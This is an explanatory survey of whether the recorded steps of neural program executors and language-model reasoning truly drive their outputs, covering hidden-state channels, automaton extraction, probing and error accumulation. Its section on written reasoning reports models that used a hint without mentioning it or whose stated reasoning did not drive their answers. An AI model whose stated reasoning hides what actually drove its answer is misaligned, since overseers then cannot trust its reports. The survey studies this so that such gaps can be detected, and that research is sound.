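*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models by editing their traces. In one of its four tasks, a language model received a short Python function and an input, wrote an execution trace and predicted the function's output. The researchers then changed the value of one variable so that the trace implied a different output, and asked the model to predict the output again.

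The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave the output implied by its own trace 74% of the time before the edit, but only 16% of the time did it match the trace both before and after. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 60% and 43%. Ignoring the edit is not necessarily a mistake, because the function is still there and contradicts the altered trace. However, explicitly telling Qwen3-8B to give the trace priority made no difference, and it stayed at 30%. The larger Qwen models often did worse than the smaller ones, and Somov and colleagues think that models good at code calculate the output directly from the function.

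In most cases, the gap between the two measures fell below 3 percentage points when the model had to pass its trace to an external tool that calculated the answer. The NPI works similarly, with ordinary code turning its actions into a result. Using the tool guarantees that the answer follows from the trace it receives, but doesn't show why the model wrote that trace.

*CASE* (2026) describes a similar method for language models, which blocks attention from the answer to the original instruction so that the answer has to depend on the written reasoning. The instruction could still influence the answer indirectly, because the activations at the reasoning tokens may contain information from it that the text doesn't express. A scratch pad that holds only digits can't pass on information in that way.

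### Written reasoning in language models

Most language models reason in free prose, and recent studies have found that the influence of this prose on their answers varies widely. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, introduced an error into one step of problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved and let the model continue. It still gave the right answer in 94.5% of cases on school mathematics, but gave a wrong answer in 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. Editing the text may overstate how much a model relies on it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, instead replaced the activations at a stated step with those from a run in which that step was different. On artificial lookup tasks, this changed Qwen3-4B's answer to the predicted one 76.9% of the time, compared with 88.2% for text edits. In a smaller model, the rate fell from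 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, conclude that faithfulness must be tested causally, because written reasoning can involve the same internal concepts as the answer without those concepts driving the answer. Written reasoning can also leave out what did drive the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models often used a hint in the question without mentioning it, along with evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem.

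## The hidden state as a channel the trace does not record

A recurrent controller's trace can leave out part of what drove its output, much as a language model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. In the NPI, each step output depends on the recorded step input and on the hidden state from the previous step, which the trace does not record. Training scores only the step outputs, so two controllers that produce the same step outputs on every training trace get the same score, whatever their hidden states contain.

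The hidden state lets earlier steps influence later ones in ways the trace does not record. In Reed and de Freitas's NPI, the core has two layers of 256 units, and each unit passes on two numbers, its output and the content of its memory cell, so 1,024 numbers go from one step to the next. The trace records only a program name, three integers and a stop decision as the output of that step.

The 1,024 numbers are not independent, since a unit's output depends on its cell, but an unwanted dependency needs very little storage. For example, counting to 31 takes five bits, which five units could hold if each were either on or off.

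### Two controllers that fit the same traces

Suppose the training traces cover sums of up to 20 columns, and consider two possible controllers for ADD. Controller A looks only at the current column and stops when it finds no digits there. Controller B does the same, but its hidden state also contains n, the number of columns processed so far. After column n, it computes the score 4 × (n − 24.5) and converts it into a stop probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

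Column 19 is the last one after which any training trace continues. The score there is −22 and the probability of wrongly stopping is about 3 in 10 billion, so gradient descent has almost nothing to correct. After column 24, the score is −2 and the probability of stopping is 0.12, still below the NPI's threshold of 0.5. After column 25, the score is 2 and the probability is 0.88, so the controller stops, leaving the last five columns of a 30-column sum unadded.

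| Check | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on sums of up to 20 columns | Passes | Passes |
| Comparison with the reference program during a 30-column sum | Passes | Fails at the stop decision after column 25 |
| Search for a column count in the hidden state | May find one | Finds one |

The two controllers behave identically on short sums, so no test on those sums can distinguish them. A run-time check catches B's mistake when it happens, so the wrong sum can be rejected, but it gives no warning during shorter runs. The check also has to cover the decision to stop, because the column invariant holds for all 25 columns that B adds and would miss the mistake.

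Inspecting the hidden state could expose B before it fails, but finding a count there is not enough, because A might also carry a count that has no effect on its steps. An inspector could test whether the count affects the steps by copying the hidden state from column 24 of one run into column 3 of another. B would then stop after column 4, while A would continue.

### Networks that fit every trace and still fail

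Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) study a close counterpart to this example in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*. They trained networks to perform breadth-first search on graphs, which are points (nodes) joined by links. The search starts at one node, reaches its neighbors at the first step, their neighbors at the second, and so on. The executor has a hidden state for each node and predicts at every step which nodes the search has reached. Training supervises all these predictions. Researchers in this field call the recorded intermediate states hints.

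Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained the same design 23 times with different random seeds, on graphs with at most 16 nodes. The search needed more than five steps on only 1% of these graphs. Six of the networks reproduced every recorded step on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on much deeper graphs with many links per node. They executed some steps correctly, then marked nodes as reached before the search had reached them. This happened to between 22% and 92% of the nodes, depending on the network.

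To test whether the hidden state was responsible, the researchers set it to zero every four steps while the networks ran, but kept the list of reached nodes, which is part of the recorded state. This fully repaired five of the six networks without retraining. In the sixth, the error began by the fifth step.

They then tested whether these networks were counting steps, as controller B counts columns. One input, the number of links at each node, was unusually high in the graphs that caused errors. They held this input at a typical value for the first k steps and then restored it. If the hidden state were counting, it would keep counting during those steps, and the error would be delayed by no more than the switch itself required. If the state drifted only in response to unusual inputs, the error would come k steps later than usual.

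In one network, the error normally began at step 16. After 32 steps with the typical input, the error would begin at step 33 if the network counted and at step 48 if it drifted. It began at step 40. Under a rule the researchers had fixed in advance, three of the six networks drifted, three fell between the two predictions, and none counted.

Some of the benchmark's models behaved more like controller B. Among those that fitted small graphs well, 3 of 7 networks of one design and 1 of 10 of another began making errors at nearly the same step on sparse and dense graphs. The errors began at step 18 or later. A counter would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not examine what these networks' hidden states contained.

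### Does trace supervision prevent shortcuts?

In a 2018 survey of neural program synthesis, Kant writes that a network trained on inputs and outputs can find shortcuts in the space of programs, and that full trace supervision prevents this. Kant presents this restriction partly as a drawback, since a shortcut might be useful for a task that nobody knows how to do efficiently.

The claim is reasonable if a shortcut means a different sequence of steps. A network trained on traces of bubble sort can't switch to merge sort without making many errors on those traces. But the traces don't determine how the network chooses its steps. Controller B takes every recorded step and still depends on a column count irrelevant to addition. Later in the same survey, Kant accepts that the original NPI was probably overfitting to irrelevant features such as input length.

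In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song attribute failures on complex inputs to unwanted dependencies that networks learn to store in the hidden state. Their topological sort experiment offers some support. After training on a single trace, the non-recursive version solved 6.7% of new five-point graphs and none with eight points. The recursive version, whose extra calls reset its hidden state more often, solved every graph they tried, up to 70 points.

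This evidence is indirect. Cai, Shin and Song did not examine the hidden states, and the extra calls also change what each program has to learn. Still, the low-level steps were the same, so it is hard to attribute the difference to them.

Kant's claim also assumes that the network learns to reproduce the traces. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, studied a standard model trained on both the steps and the final output of insertion sort. Its error on the final output fell quickly, while its error on the steps hardly changed. They then applied the part of the model that normally produces the final answer to the hidden state after each step. By step 4, this gave the correct order for 32 of 64 lists, none of which insertion sort would have finished before step 14.

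Mylonas and Spyropoulos interpret this as a shortcut to the output, although their test doesn't show which method the model used. Unlike controller B's count, this problem would be easy to notice in the predicted steps, because most of them were wrong. The NPI can't take this shortcut because it has no separate output, and its answer is whatever its steps leave on the scratch pad. For models that do have a separate output, even good steps may not be enough. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) reports that a model whose steps aligned with the original algorithm still failed to capture exactly how the final result depended on them.

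### What a reset removes

The NPI resets its hidden state at every call, which narrows the channel. A program can receive information from its caller only through its name, its arguments and the environment, and a complete log includes all three. The program can pass results back only by changing the environment.

Within a call, however, the hidden state survives from step to step, even while subprograms run. How long information can remain hidden therefore depends on how many steps a single call makes. The traces that Reed and de Freitas print imply these numbers:

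| Program | Steps in one call | For 20 columns or 20 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ADD1 (add one column) | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| CARRY | 3 | 3 |
| LSHIFT, in addition | 4 | 4 |
| ADD | 2 per column | 40 |
| BUBBLE (one sweep of the array) | 1 per number | 20 |
| BUBBLESORT | 2 per number | 40 |

An inspector can test the first three programs on every situation likely to arise. The other three take more steps on longer inputs. In a 3,000-digit sum, ADD updates its hidden state about 6,000 times, but in training it never made more than about 40 updates.

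The NPI's sorting failure near length 60 occurred in these longer-running programs. ADD is also one of them, yet it made no mistakes at 3,000 digits, so a long-lived hidden state makes such failures possible but not inevitable. Recursion can keep every call short, which makes it possible to prove some learned programs correct.

### When the controller needs its history

Removing the hidden state altogether would close the channel, but some programs, such as LSHIFT, need it to keep track of which pointers they have moved. Suppose the NPI is adding 111 and 222 and has just written a 3 in the ones column. LSHIFT then receives these observations:

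| Step | First number | Second number | Carry | Output | Pointer to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | blank | 3 | First number |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | blank | 3 | Second number |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | blank | 3 | Carry |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | blank | 3 | Output |

The program and its arguments stay the same too, so a controller without history would make the same choice each time and move the first pointer again at step 2.

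A designer could put this information in the trace instead. For example, LSHIFT could have an argument that specifies which pointer comes next, or the designer could replace LSHIFT with four programs that each move one pointer. The step input would then determine the correct step output, and the controller would no longer need its hidden state. But the designer first has to notice what is missing from the step input, and the traces become more complicated.

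### Controllers without history

In some tasks, the record already contains everything the next step needs. Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, studied CLRS-30, a benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms whose hints give the entire state of the algorithm at every step. These tasks have the Markov property:

P(next state | current state and all earlier states) = P(next state | current state).

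Earlier states add nothing once the current one is known, so Bohde and colleagues removed the hidden state that their baseline model carried between steps. They called the new model ForgetNet. They also built a gated version, G-ForgetNet, which multiplies the old hidden state by learned numbers between 0 and 1, with a penalty during training for letting much of it through. All three models trained on inputs of up to 16 items, and most tests used 64. These are some of their scores, in percent:

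| Algorithm | Baseline with history | ForgetNet | G-ForgetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 30.3 | 97.1 | 74.3 |
| Insertion sort | 70.6 | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| Simple string matching | 80.3 | 62.2 | 97.0 |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths between all pairs) | 53.0 | 38.1 | 56.3 |
| Average of all 30 | about 73 | 79.0 | 82.9 |

ForgetNet beat the baseline on 23 of the 30 algorithms. Bohde and colleagues attribute its weaker results to early training, when the model's predicted states are often wrong and, without a hidden state, it has only those predictions to work from at the next step. The gated version avoids this problem by using history early in training, and it beat the baseline on all 30.

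On Floyd–Warshall, the amount of history passing through the gate fell almost to zero during training. An inspector needs it to be exactly zero, because very small numbers can still carry a count. Setting the gate to zero after training and repeating the tests would show whether the model still depended on its history.

Removing the hidden state does not prevent mistakes that come from relying on visible inputs. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained a version of their search network without history, and all 23 copies were perfect on the deep, dense graphs, compared with 17 of 23 for the original. But on shallow random graphs with 800 nodes, the version without history identified the node the search had come from only 69% of the time. When they instead removed the link-count input and kept the hidden state, accuracy on these graphs rose to 100%. Errors are still easier to study in a controller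 without history, because an inspector can reproduce any of them from the input to a single step.

The researchers also tried a milder remedy, keeping the hidden state but stopping the training signal from passing back through it, so that an error at one step could not directly adjust how earlier steps had prepared the state. None of the 23 networks then failed on the deep graphs, down from 6, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a variant that summed the neighbors' states instead of averaging them and had no link-count input, 10 of 23 networks still failed, compared with 15 under ordinary training. The milder remedy makes it harder for networks to learn to use the hidden state as an unrecorded channel, but does not prevent it.

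### A small set of named states

Another option is to keep the state but restrict it to a short list of possibilities and include it in the trace. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) does this in the model whose design resembles Silva's. After each step, the model converts the vector at every node into one of a fixed set of states. It can select operations that move or add continuous values such as distances, but ordinary code does the arithmetic.

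Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their model on graphs of at most 16 nodes, and it made no errors on any of six graph algorithms when tested on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. A standard model performing breadth-first search on 1,600-node graphs got 98.5% of nodes right but never got every node in a graph right. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the conversion to discrete states, their model did no better than the standard ones.

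The restriction also makes the model much easier to check. At each step, a node receives exactly one message, and its next state depends only on that message and its current state. With six possible states and six possible messages, for example, there would be 36 combinations to test. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tested the possible transitions of their trained models this way, and checked separately that each node selected its message correctly.

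A model with discrete states can still learn to count. When the researchers trained models for breadth-first search without supervising the steps, a model with k node states tended to use them to number the layers of the graph by distance from the start, and it stopped following the algorithm beyond layer k. This is similar to controller B's fault, but an inspector can see it by reading a short list of states and can know the limit in advance.

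Choosing the states and supervising them can take a lot of knowledge about the algorithm. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a discrete model for insertion sort with six states, which mark roles such as "the number now moving into place". They trained it on lists of 16 numbers, and it correctly sorted all its test lists of 64 and 128. They gave it the result of each comparison and trained it to recognize when a number had reached its place. Without this last training signal, it sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16, although its inputs contained the necessary information.

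### Extracting an automaton

If a controller already has a continuous hidden state, an inspector can look for a simpler description of what it does, such as a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows each input. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a basic way to extract an automaton from a recurrent network. The method treats the hidden state after each input sequence as a separate state of the automaton, then merges indistinguishable states.

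An automaton for controller A's stop decision would need only one state besides "stopped", because A treats every column alike. Controller B would need a chain of 25 states, one for each value of its count. Anyone who saw that chain would have a clear reason to suspect B, even without testing a 26-column sum.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, developed a more efficient method for networks that accept or reject strings of symbols. It works as follows:

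1. A standard learning algorithm asks the network to classify selected strings and proposes a small automaton that fits the answers.
2. The method builds a second automaton by dividing the network's hidden states into regions, starting with a single region.
3. It compares the two automata, looking for a string on which they disagree.
4. It runs the network on that string. If the proposed automaton was wrong, the learning algorithm corrects it. If the regions were too coarse, the method splits one of them.
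5. It repeats the comparison until the two automata agree or time runs out.

The method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven simple languages in under two seconds. For networks trained on random languages that require ten states, it had a limit of 30 seconds and produced automata that agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test strings on average. An older method, which splits the range of every hidden number in two, did not finish in 1,000 seconds on the same networks and often produced more than 60,000 states.

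Weiss and colleagues also found mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. They trained one network to recognize simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, their method found short strings without an @ sign that the network accepted. Random sampling found no new mistakes in 400 seconds.

The method could not fully describe the email network. After about three minutes it proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues report that this regularly happens with networks that have failed to learn the intended rule. Failure to find a small automaton is therefore a useful warning, but finding one does not prove that it matches the network, because the two automata can agree with each other and still differ from the network.

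Applying this to an NPI would take further work, since an NPI's next observation depends on its own actions and it has to choose among many step outputs. Methods that divide up the hidden state in advance would be impractical. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the computation these methods need grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state, which limits them to small networks. Splitting the range of each of the NPI's 1,024 hidden-state values in two would give 2^1024 regions, or about 10^308. Weiss and colleagues' method avoids this by splitting regions only when a particular string requires it.

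Their method also needs a finite list of input symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) removes this requirement. It uses a network's recorded runs to infer a deliberately permissive automaton, which allows all of the network's traces and possibly others. If this automaton allowed no forbidden sequence, the network could not produce one.

### Probing the hidden state

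A probe tests whether the hidden state contains a particular piece of information, such as the number of columns so far. It is usually a small model trained to predict that information from the hidden state. Mylonas and Spyropoulos reused the decoder that produced the model's final answer as their probe, so they did not need to train one.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi used a similar reading to follow errors as they developed. They supplied the correct list of reached nodes at every step, so that earlier mistakes could not influence later ones, and measured how close the network came to marking a node as reached before the search reached it. In the failing networks, high link counts made this score climb over many steps until it crossed the threshold. With typical link counts, it rose at most a fifth as much over the same period. An inspector who monitored the score could have anticipated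 the error while every predicted step was still correct.

To test whether the hidden state caused the errors, they also copied it between runs. When they started a new run with a hidden state that had already gone through k steps with high link counts, the error came k steps earlier in all six failing networks. None of the healthy networks they tested went wrong after such a transfer. These experiments did not identify which part of the hidden state was changing. They also show the risk of probing for only one suspected cause. A search for a step count could have missed the problem, because none of the six networks met the test for counting.

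## Why learned steps go wrong on unfamiliar inputs

A drifting hidden state is only one of the reasons why an executor that matches every training trace can fail later. Most failures begin with an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in training. An executor can meet something unfamiliar in at least four ways:

- The input is longer, such as a list of 60 numbers after training on lists of up to 20.
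- The input combines familiar parts in a new way, such as a new program made of instructions that all occurred in training.
- The input contains something the network has never observed, such as a new model of car or a new number.
- The executor has already made a mistake and now faces a scratch pad that appears in no correct trace. This can happen even when the original input was ordinary.

### Locality

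An executor works through a long input one step at a time, so the input's length need not matter if the input to every step is familiar. Column addition, for example, has only 200 cases. If these are equally common, it takes an average of about 1,200 columns of training data, or 60 sums of 20 digits, to include them all. A 3,000-digit sum then contains no new kind of column, which explains why locality helps with long sums.

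Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, compared two ways of presenting a sorting task to a controller. They trained controllers to imitate hand-written sorting programs on lists of 10 to 20 numbers. At every step, the first controller received the results of comparing every pair of numbers in the list and chose two positions to swap. A list of 20 numbers requires 190 comparisons per step, and a list of 1,000 requires 499,500.

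The second controller had four movable pointers. It received only the order of the pointers, the order of the numbers under them, and how each of those numbers compared with its immediate neighbors. It could swap a number with the next one, move a pointer by one place, or move a pointer to the position of another. This gives 28 possible instructions and at most about 35 billion possible step inputs, however long the list is. Li and colleagues tested both controllers on 100 random lists of each length:

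| Numbers in the list | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists sorted with the full view | 72% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lists sorted with four pointers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full-view controller also failed on some lists that were shorter than those in training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of locality, because the two controllers also had different instructions and network designs. But the second result is impressive by itself, since even hand-written insertion sort needs about 500,000 of these steps to sort 1,000 numbers.

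The NPI's sorting failure suggests that a local view of the data may not be enough if the controller also has a hidden state. The hidden state is effectively another input, and on a long array it can take values that never occurred in training. Li and colleagues removed recurrent memory from their controllers, so anything a controller needed to remember had to be stored in the environment. They consider this important for preventing errors from accumulating over long runs.

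An executor may change its method on longer inputs and still get every answer right, so checking only its answers can miss the change. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller to find a number in an ordered list in as few steps as possible, with binary search as its teacher. It gave the right answer on every test list. With 20 numbers, it took an average of 4.1 steps, compared with 6.3 for binary search, but with 1,000 numbers it took 85.8, compared with 21.8. On lists far longer than those used in training, its number of steps grew in proportion to the length of the list, which is typical of searching from one end.

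### When each step sees the whole input

A standard transformer's attention can draw on every number in the list, not only on a local part of it. It scores each number and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. If the correct number scores 4 points higher than all the others, which are tied, it gets 89% of the weight in a list of 8. In a list of 100, it gets only 36%, because the other 99 numbers each get a small share.

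*Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of blurring in a transformer trained to perform selection sort on lists of up to 8 numbers, with supervision on its intermediate states as well as the final list. The transformer did reasonably well at length 8 but scored below 10% at length 100. Its attention was sharp for roughly the first 8 numbers it produced and then spread out, and it often produced the same number repeatedly. It also confused numbers that were close together, such as 53 and 54.

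One solution was a mask that hides the numbers already placed in the sorted list. The network points to the number it has selected, and a small second network uses that pointer to update the mask. After training on lists of at most 8 numbers, the network with the mask sorted lists of 25, 50, 75 and 100 numbers without error. Similar networks performed merge sort and two graph algorithms at the same sizes with at least 99.98% accuracy.

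Even with the mask, selection sort isn't local, because its first step still has to find the smallest of all 100 numbers. Yan and colleagues explain that the mask allowed the network to learn much larger differences between scores. If the correct number's score led the others by 10 points instead of 4, that number would keep 99.6% of the weight in a list of 100, but only about 2% in a list of a million. Tests on lists of up to 100 numbers therefore can't show that the method works at any length.

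Longer lists can also contain more closely spaced numbers. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. In a random list of 16 numbers between 1 and 256, about 6% of neighbors in the sorted order differ by exactly 1. The share is 50% in a list of 128 and 100% in a list of 256. A network can therefore score almost perfectly at length 16 without reliably distinguishing consecutive numbers, but not on long lists.

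All of these networks reached 100% accuracy at the training length, but they had learned two different methods. Those that sorted with only the first attention layer failed on longer lists, while those that used both layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly. In one set of 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 26 used both layers. When Gatmiry and colleagues made the second layer's starting weights slightly larger, all of them used both.

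The weaker method, which used only the first layer, also failed on short lists of consecutive numbers, which random testing would almost never produce. An inspector who had considered how longer lists differ could have found the fault at length 16. Using both layers is not always better, however. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the networks that used one layer did better on long lists.

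### How errors accumulate

Even a very low error rate can ruin a long run. In the traces that Reed and de Freitas print, each sweep of bubble sort takes 8 calls for each of its N − 1 comparisons, plus 4 more. There are N sweeps, so sorting N numbers takes

N × (8(N − 1) + 4) = 8N(N − 1) + 4N

calls, not counting swaps. That is 3,120 calls for 20 numbers and 28,560 for 60. Tripling the length of the array makes the run about nine times longer.

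Suppose each call has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. A run on 20 numbers takes 3,120 calls, so the probability that it has no mistakes is 0.9999^3,120, or about 73%. A run on 60 numbers takes 28,560 calls, which lowers the probability to 0.9999^28,560, or about 6%. For 99% of the longer runs to have no mistakes, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 2.8 million.

Treating errors as independent is an idealization, because the NPI's controller is deterministic. Given the same observation, program, arguments and hidden state, it always produces the same output, so it gets that situation either right every time or wrong every time.

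Independent errors also don't explain the NPI's failure well. If they were rare enough for 99% of 20-number sorts to succeed, about 91% of 60-number sorts would still succeed, and the remaining mistakes would be spread over all kinds of steps. But the NPI began to fail near length 60, and its mistakes were all of one kind, sweeps of the wrong length. A systematic fault in counting would explain both the late onset and the repeated mistake. The errors of Silva's wider model also look systematic, because they began near step 494 whatever the program's length.

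If a controller has a counting fault like controller B's, an inspector who measures its error rate on many short lists and uses that to predict the failure rate on long ones will predict far too few failures. This method would work if errors were independent.

### Recorded states and the executor's own states

Trace training starts every step from a correct recorded state, so it doesn't teach an executor to recover from its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes how much this gap between training and use can increase the errors of a learner that imitates an expert's recorded actions.

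Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the states the expert visited. If its own runs stayed in such states, it would make about Tε mistakes in T steps. But a single mistake may lead to unfamiliar states in which every later step is wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can lead to as many as T wrong steps, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε. Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the number does grow with the square of T.

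Consider an executor that has to keep an on/off flag at its starting value by copying it at every step, and that flips it by accident with probability ε. After one flip, every copy is wrong until a second accident flips it back. For a prediction task that behaves this way, Ross and colleagues give the expected number of wrong outputs as

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

With ε at 1 in 10,000 and the two bubble sort lengths, the results are:

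| | 3,120 steps | 28,560 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mistakes if every step starts from the correct state | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Expected mistakes if every step starts from the executor's own last output | about 400 | about 11,800 |

The executor would be 99.99% accurate in both cases on a test that supplied the correct state at every step, but when running by itself it would get 13% of its outputs wrong in the shorter run and 41% in the longer one.

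Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Train the learner on the expert's recorded runs.
2. Let the learner run by itself, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain the learner on all the data, and repeat from step 2.

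The learner now practices in the situations its own mistakes create. With enough rounds and data, the extra loss from its mistakes grows roughly as uTε, where T is the number of steps in the run. ε is the best error rate a single controller could achieve over all the states visited in training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

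Neural executors suit this method because their expert is usually an ordinary program, which can answer any number of queries with little computation. Li and colleagues did something similar during reinforcement learning by querying the teacher program for the right action at every step of the controller's own runs. But the reference program can't always correct an earlier mistake. Bubble sort can make up for a missed swap in a later sweep, but an addition program that finds no carry on the pad can't detect that one is missing.

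DAgger also teaches the learner only about states it visits during training. If a controller counts correctly only up to 60, its runs on lists of 20 contain no mistakes, and the expert's answers on those runs add nothing new. Exposing the fault would require running it on lists longer than 60.

### Recovering from a disturbance

A controller without memory can sometimes recover even without such practice. *Neural Task Programming* (Xu, Nair and colleagues, 2017) adapts the NPI to control a robot arm. The system takes one demonstration of a task, divides it into subtasks and calls a subprogram for each, down to commands such as "grip" and "release". Unlike the NPI, it has no hidden state and chooses each step based on the current observation, the current program and the relevant part of the demonstration.

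In a simulated test, the robot had to stack blocks in a given arrangement. After it placed each block, there was a 25% chance that a push would hit the towers, possibly knocking them down. The researchers compared their system with a version that had a recurrent controller:

| Controller | Success without pushes | Success with pushes |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden state | 86.3% | 66.3% |
| Recurrent | 88.4% | 42.2% |

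The recurrent version was slightly better when nothing went wrong, but its success rate dropped by more than half when towers could fall. Xu, Nair and colleagues attribute the difference to its greater dependence on history. To a controller without memory, blocks from a fallen tower may look much like blocks not yet stacked, which is a familiar situation. The recurrent controller also has a hidden state from building the tower, and the expert's runs did not include that state together with unstacked blocks.

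### New combinations and new perceptions

The same robot study tested new combinations of familiar parts. In one task, the robot sorted four kinds of object into four containers. The training data covered only 4 of the 256 ways to assign kinds to containers, chosen so that every kind went into every container once. On the other 252 assignments, the system succeeded more than 90% of the time, whether there were 4 objects or 40. The success rate of a version without subprograms fell from about 40% to about 25% as the number of objects grew.

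Part of the advantage came from giving each subprogram only the section of the demonstration it needed. When the researchers gave every subprogram the whole demonstration, performance fell as the tasks got larger. Limiting each subprogram to its own section is another form of locality, since the instructions for picking up one object look the same whatever the rest of the task involves.

New perceptual inputs are harder to break down into familiar parts. In the block-stacking task, the system did best when it received the exact positions of the blocks. When it used a separately trained image detector instead, the detector's errors had a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the blocks were 5 cm wide. If that standard deviation applies to each direction, the estimate would be off by more than half a block in any one direction about 21% of the time. These errors carried over into the robot's later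 decisions. A system trained to work directly from images did better than the one with the detector, but worse than the one with exact positions.

Perceptual errors make a readable trace less useful. The log might record "move to block D" exactly as the reference program would, while the gripper moves to the wrong place. On real robots, correct commands can also fail physically. Two of ten sorting trials with a real arm failed, one because of a bad grasp and the other because of a problem with collision checking. The program made no wrong decisions, so checking only its commands would have missed both failures.

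A network can handle a new input more easily if the input shares structure with the training data. Yan and colleagues wrote numbers as strings of 8 bits, so a number that never appeared in training still consisted of familiar bits. After training on 89 of the 256 possible numbers, their addition network made no errors on the test numbers it had not seen. With 64 training numbers, accuracy was 96.5%. At that rate, if errors were independent, a procedure that needed 20 such additions would get all of them right about half the time.

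### Transformers that imitate machine steps

*The Imitation Game* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to transformers that write their steps as text. It uses the Turing machine as its model, an abstract computer that repeatedly reads one cell of a tape, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighboring cell, following a finite table of rules. A language model can't overwrite its earlier text, so its trace keeps growing and the values it needs may be further and further back.

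Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on traces generated by Python programs for 18 tasks. The traces list every step in order. Each step is small, contains no loops, and begins by copying out the values it needs, so that values far apart in the text end up close together.

After training only on short addition problems, the model got 97.0% of short, 92.5% of medium and 86.5% of long problems right. Two earlier trace formats, one that labels each digit's position and one that reverses the digits, managed only 24.0% and 35.0% on the long problems. In further tests, Hua and colleagues removed one feature of the traces at a time. These are the percentages of long problems that the model solved in two of the tasks:

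| Traces | Recursive task | Greedy task |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.0 | 62.0 |
| Without small steps | 32.0 | 16.0 |
| Without every step in order | 30.8 | 11.2 |
| Without copied values | 84.8 | 30.8 |

The features help, but accuracy still falls with length. The researchers scored only the final answers, so these figures don't show how many steps were right. Training on one task also helped little on other tasks that use the same algorithm, which suggests the model learned something narrower than the algorithm.

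In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason why such traces may not extend to longer problems. They study an idealized learner with a fixed set of symbols and standard position encodings. They prove that it is guaranteed to extend its traces to much longer problems only within a limited class, roughly the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. That class probably excludes tasks like tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements, even though a transformer with the right weights could do this by writing out its steps.

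The model can lose its place when copying long strings that contain repeated symbols. It can also have trouble finding the latest value of a cell. If a trace records that a cell held 0, then 1, then 0, then 1, the model has to find the last of several similar entries.

Kraus and colleagues overcome the first obstacle by giving every cell its own marker, and the second by recording changes instead of values. Suppose the cell starts at 0 and the trace contains the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. There are two changes to 1 and one change away from it, so the cell must now hold 1. The model only has to count the changes, in any order. With this format, the idealized learner can extend its traces for any Turing machine. Longer problems need more markers, though, so the set of symbols has to grow. In experiments, markers and recorded changes also helped real transformers with longer problems.

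Another solution is to delete text that is no longer needed. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, designed a small programming language called MicroPy and trained a transformer with 59.5 million weights to execute it. At each step, the transformer either looks something up or rewrites one expression. When it finishes a subcalculation, ordinary code erases the intermediate steps and keeps only the result. As a result, no step in their tests needed more than 4,096 tokens of input, however many steps came before it.

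The model was trained on randomly generated programs with traces of at most 128 lines, then tested on 252 programs written by people. These included binary multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles, and the longest trace had 7,552 lines. The model got every token right across about 225,000 steps. Because it made no errors, its own states always matched the recorded ones.

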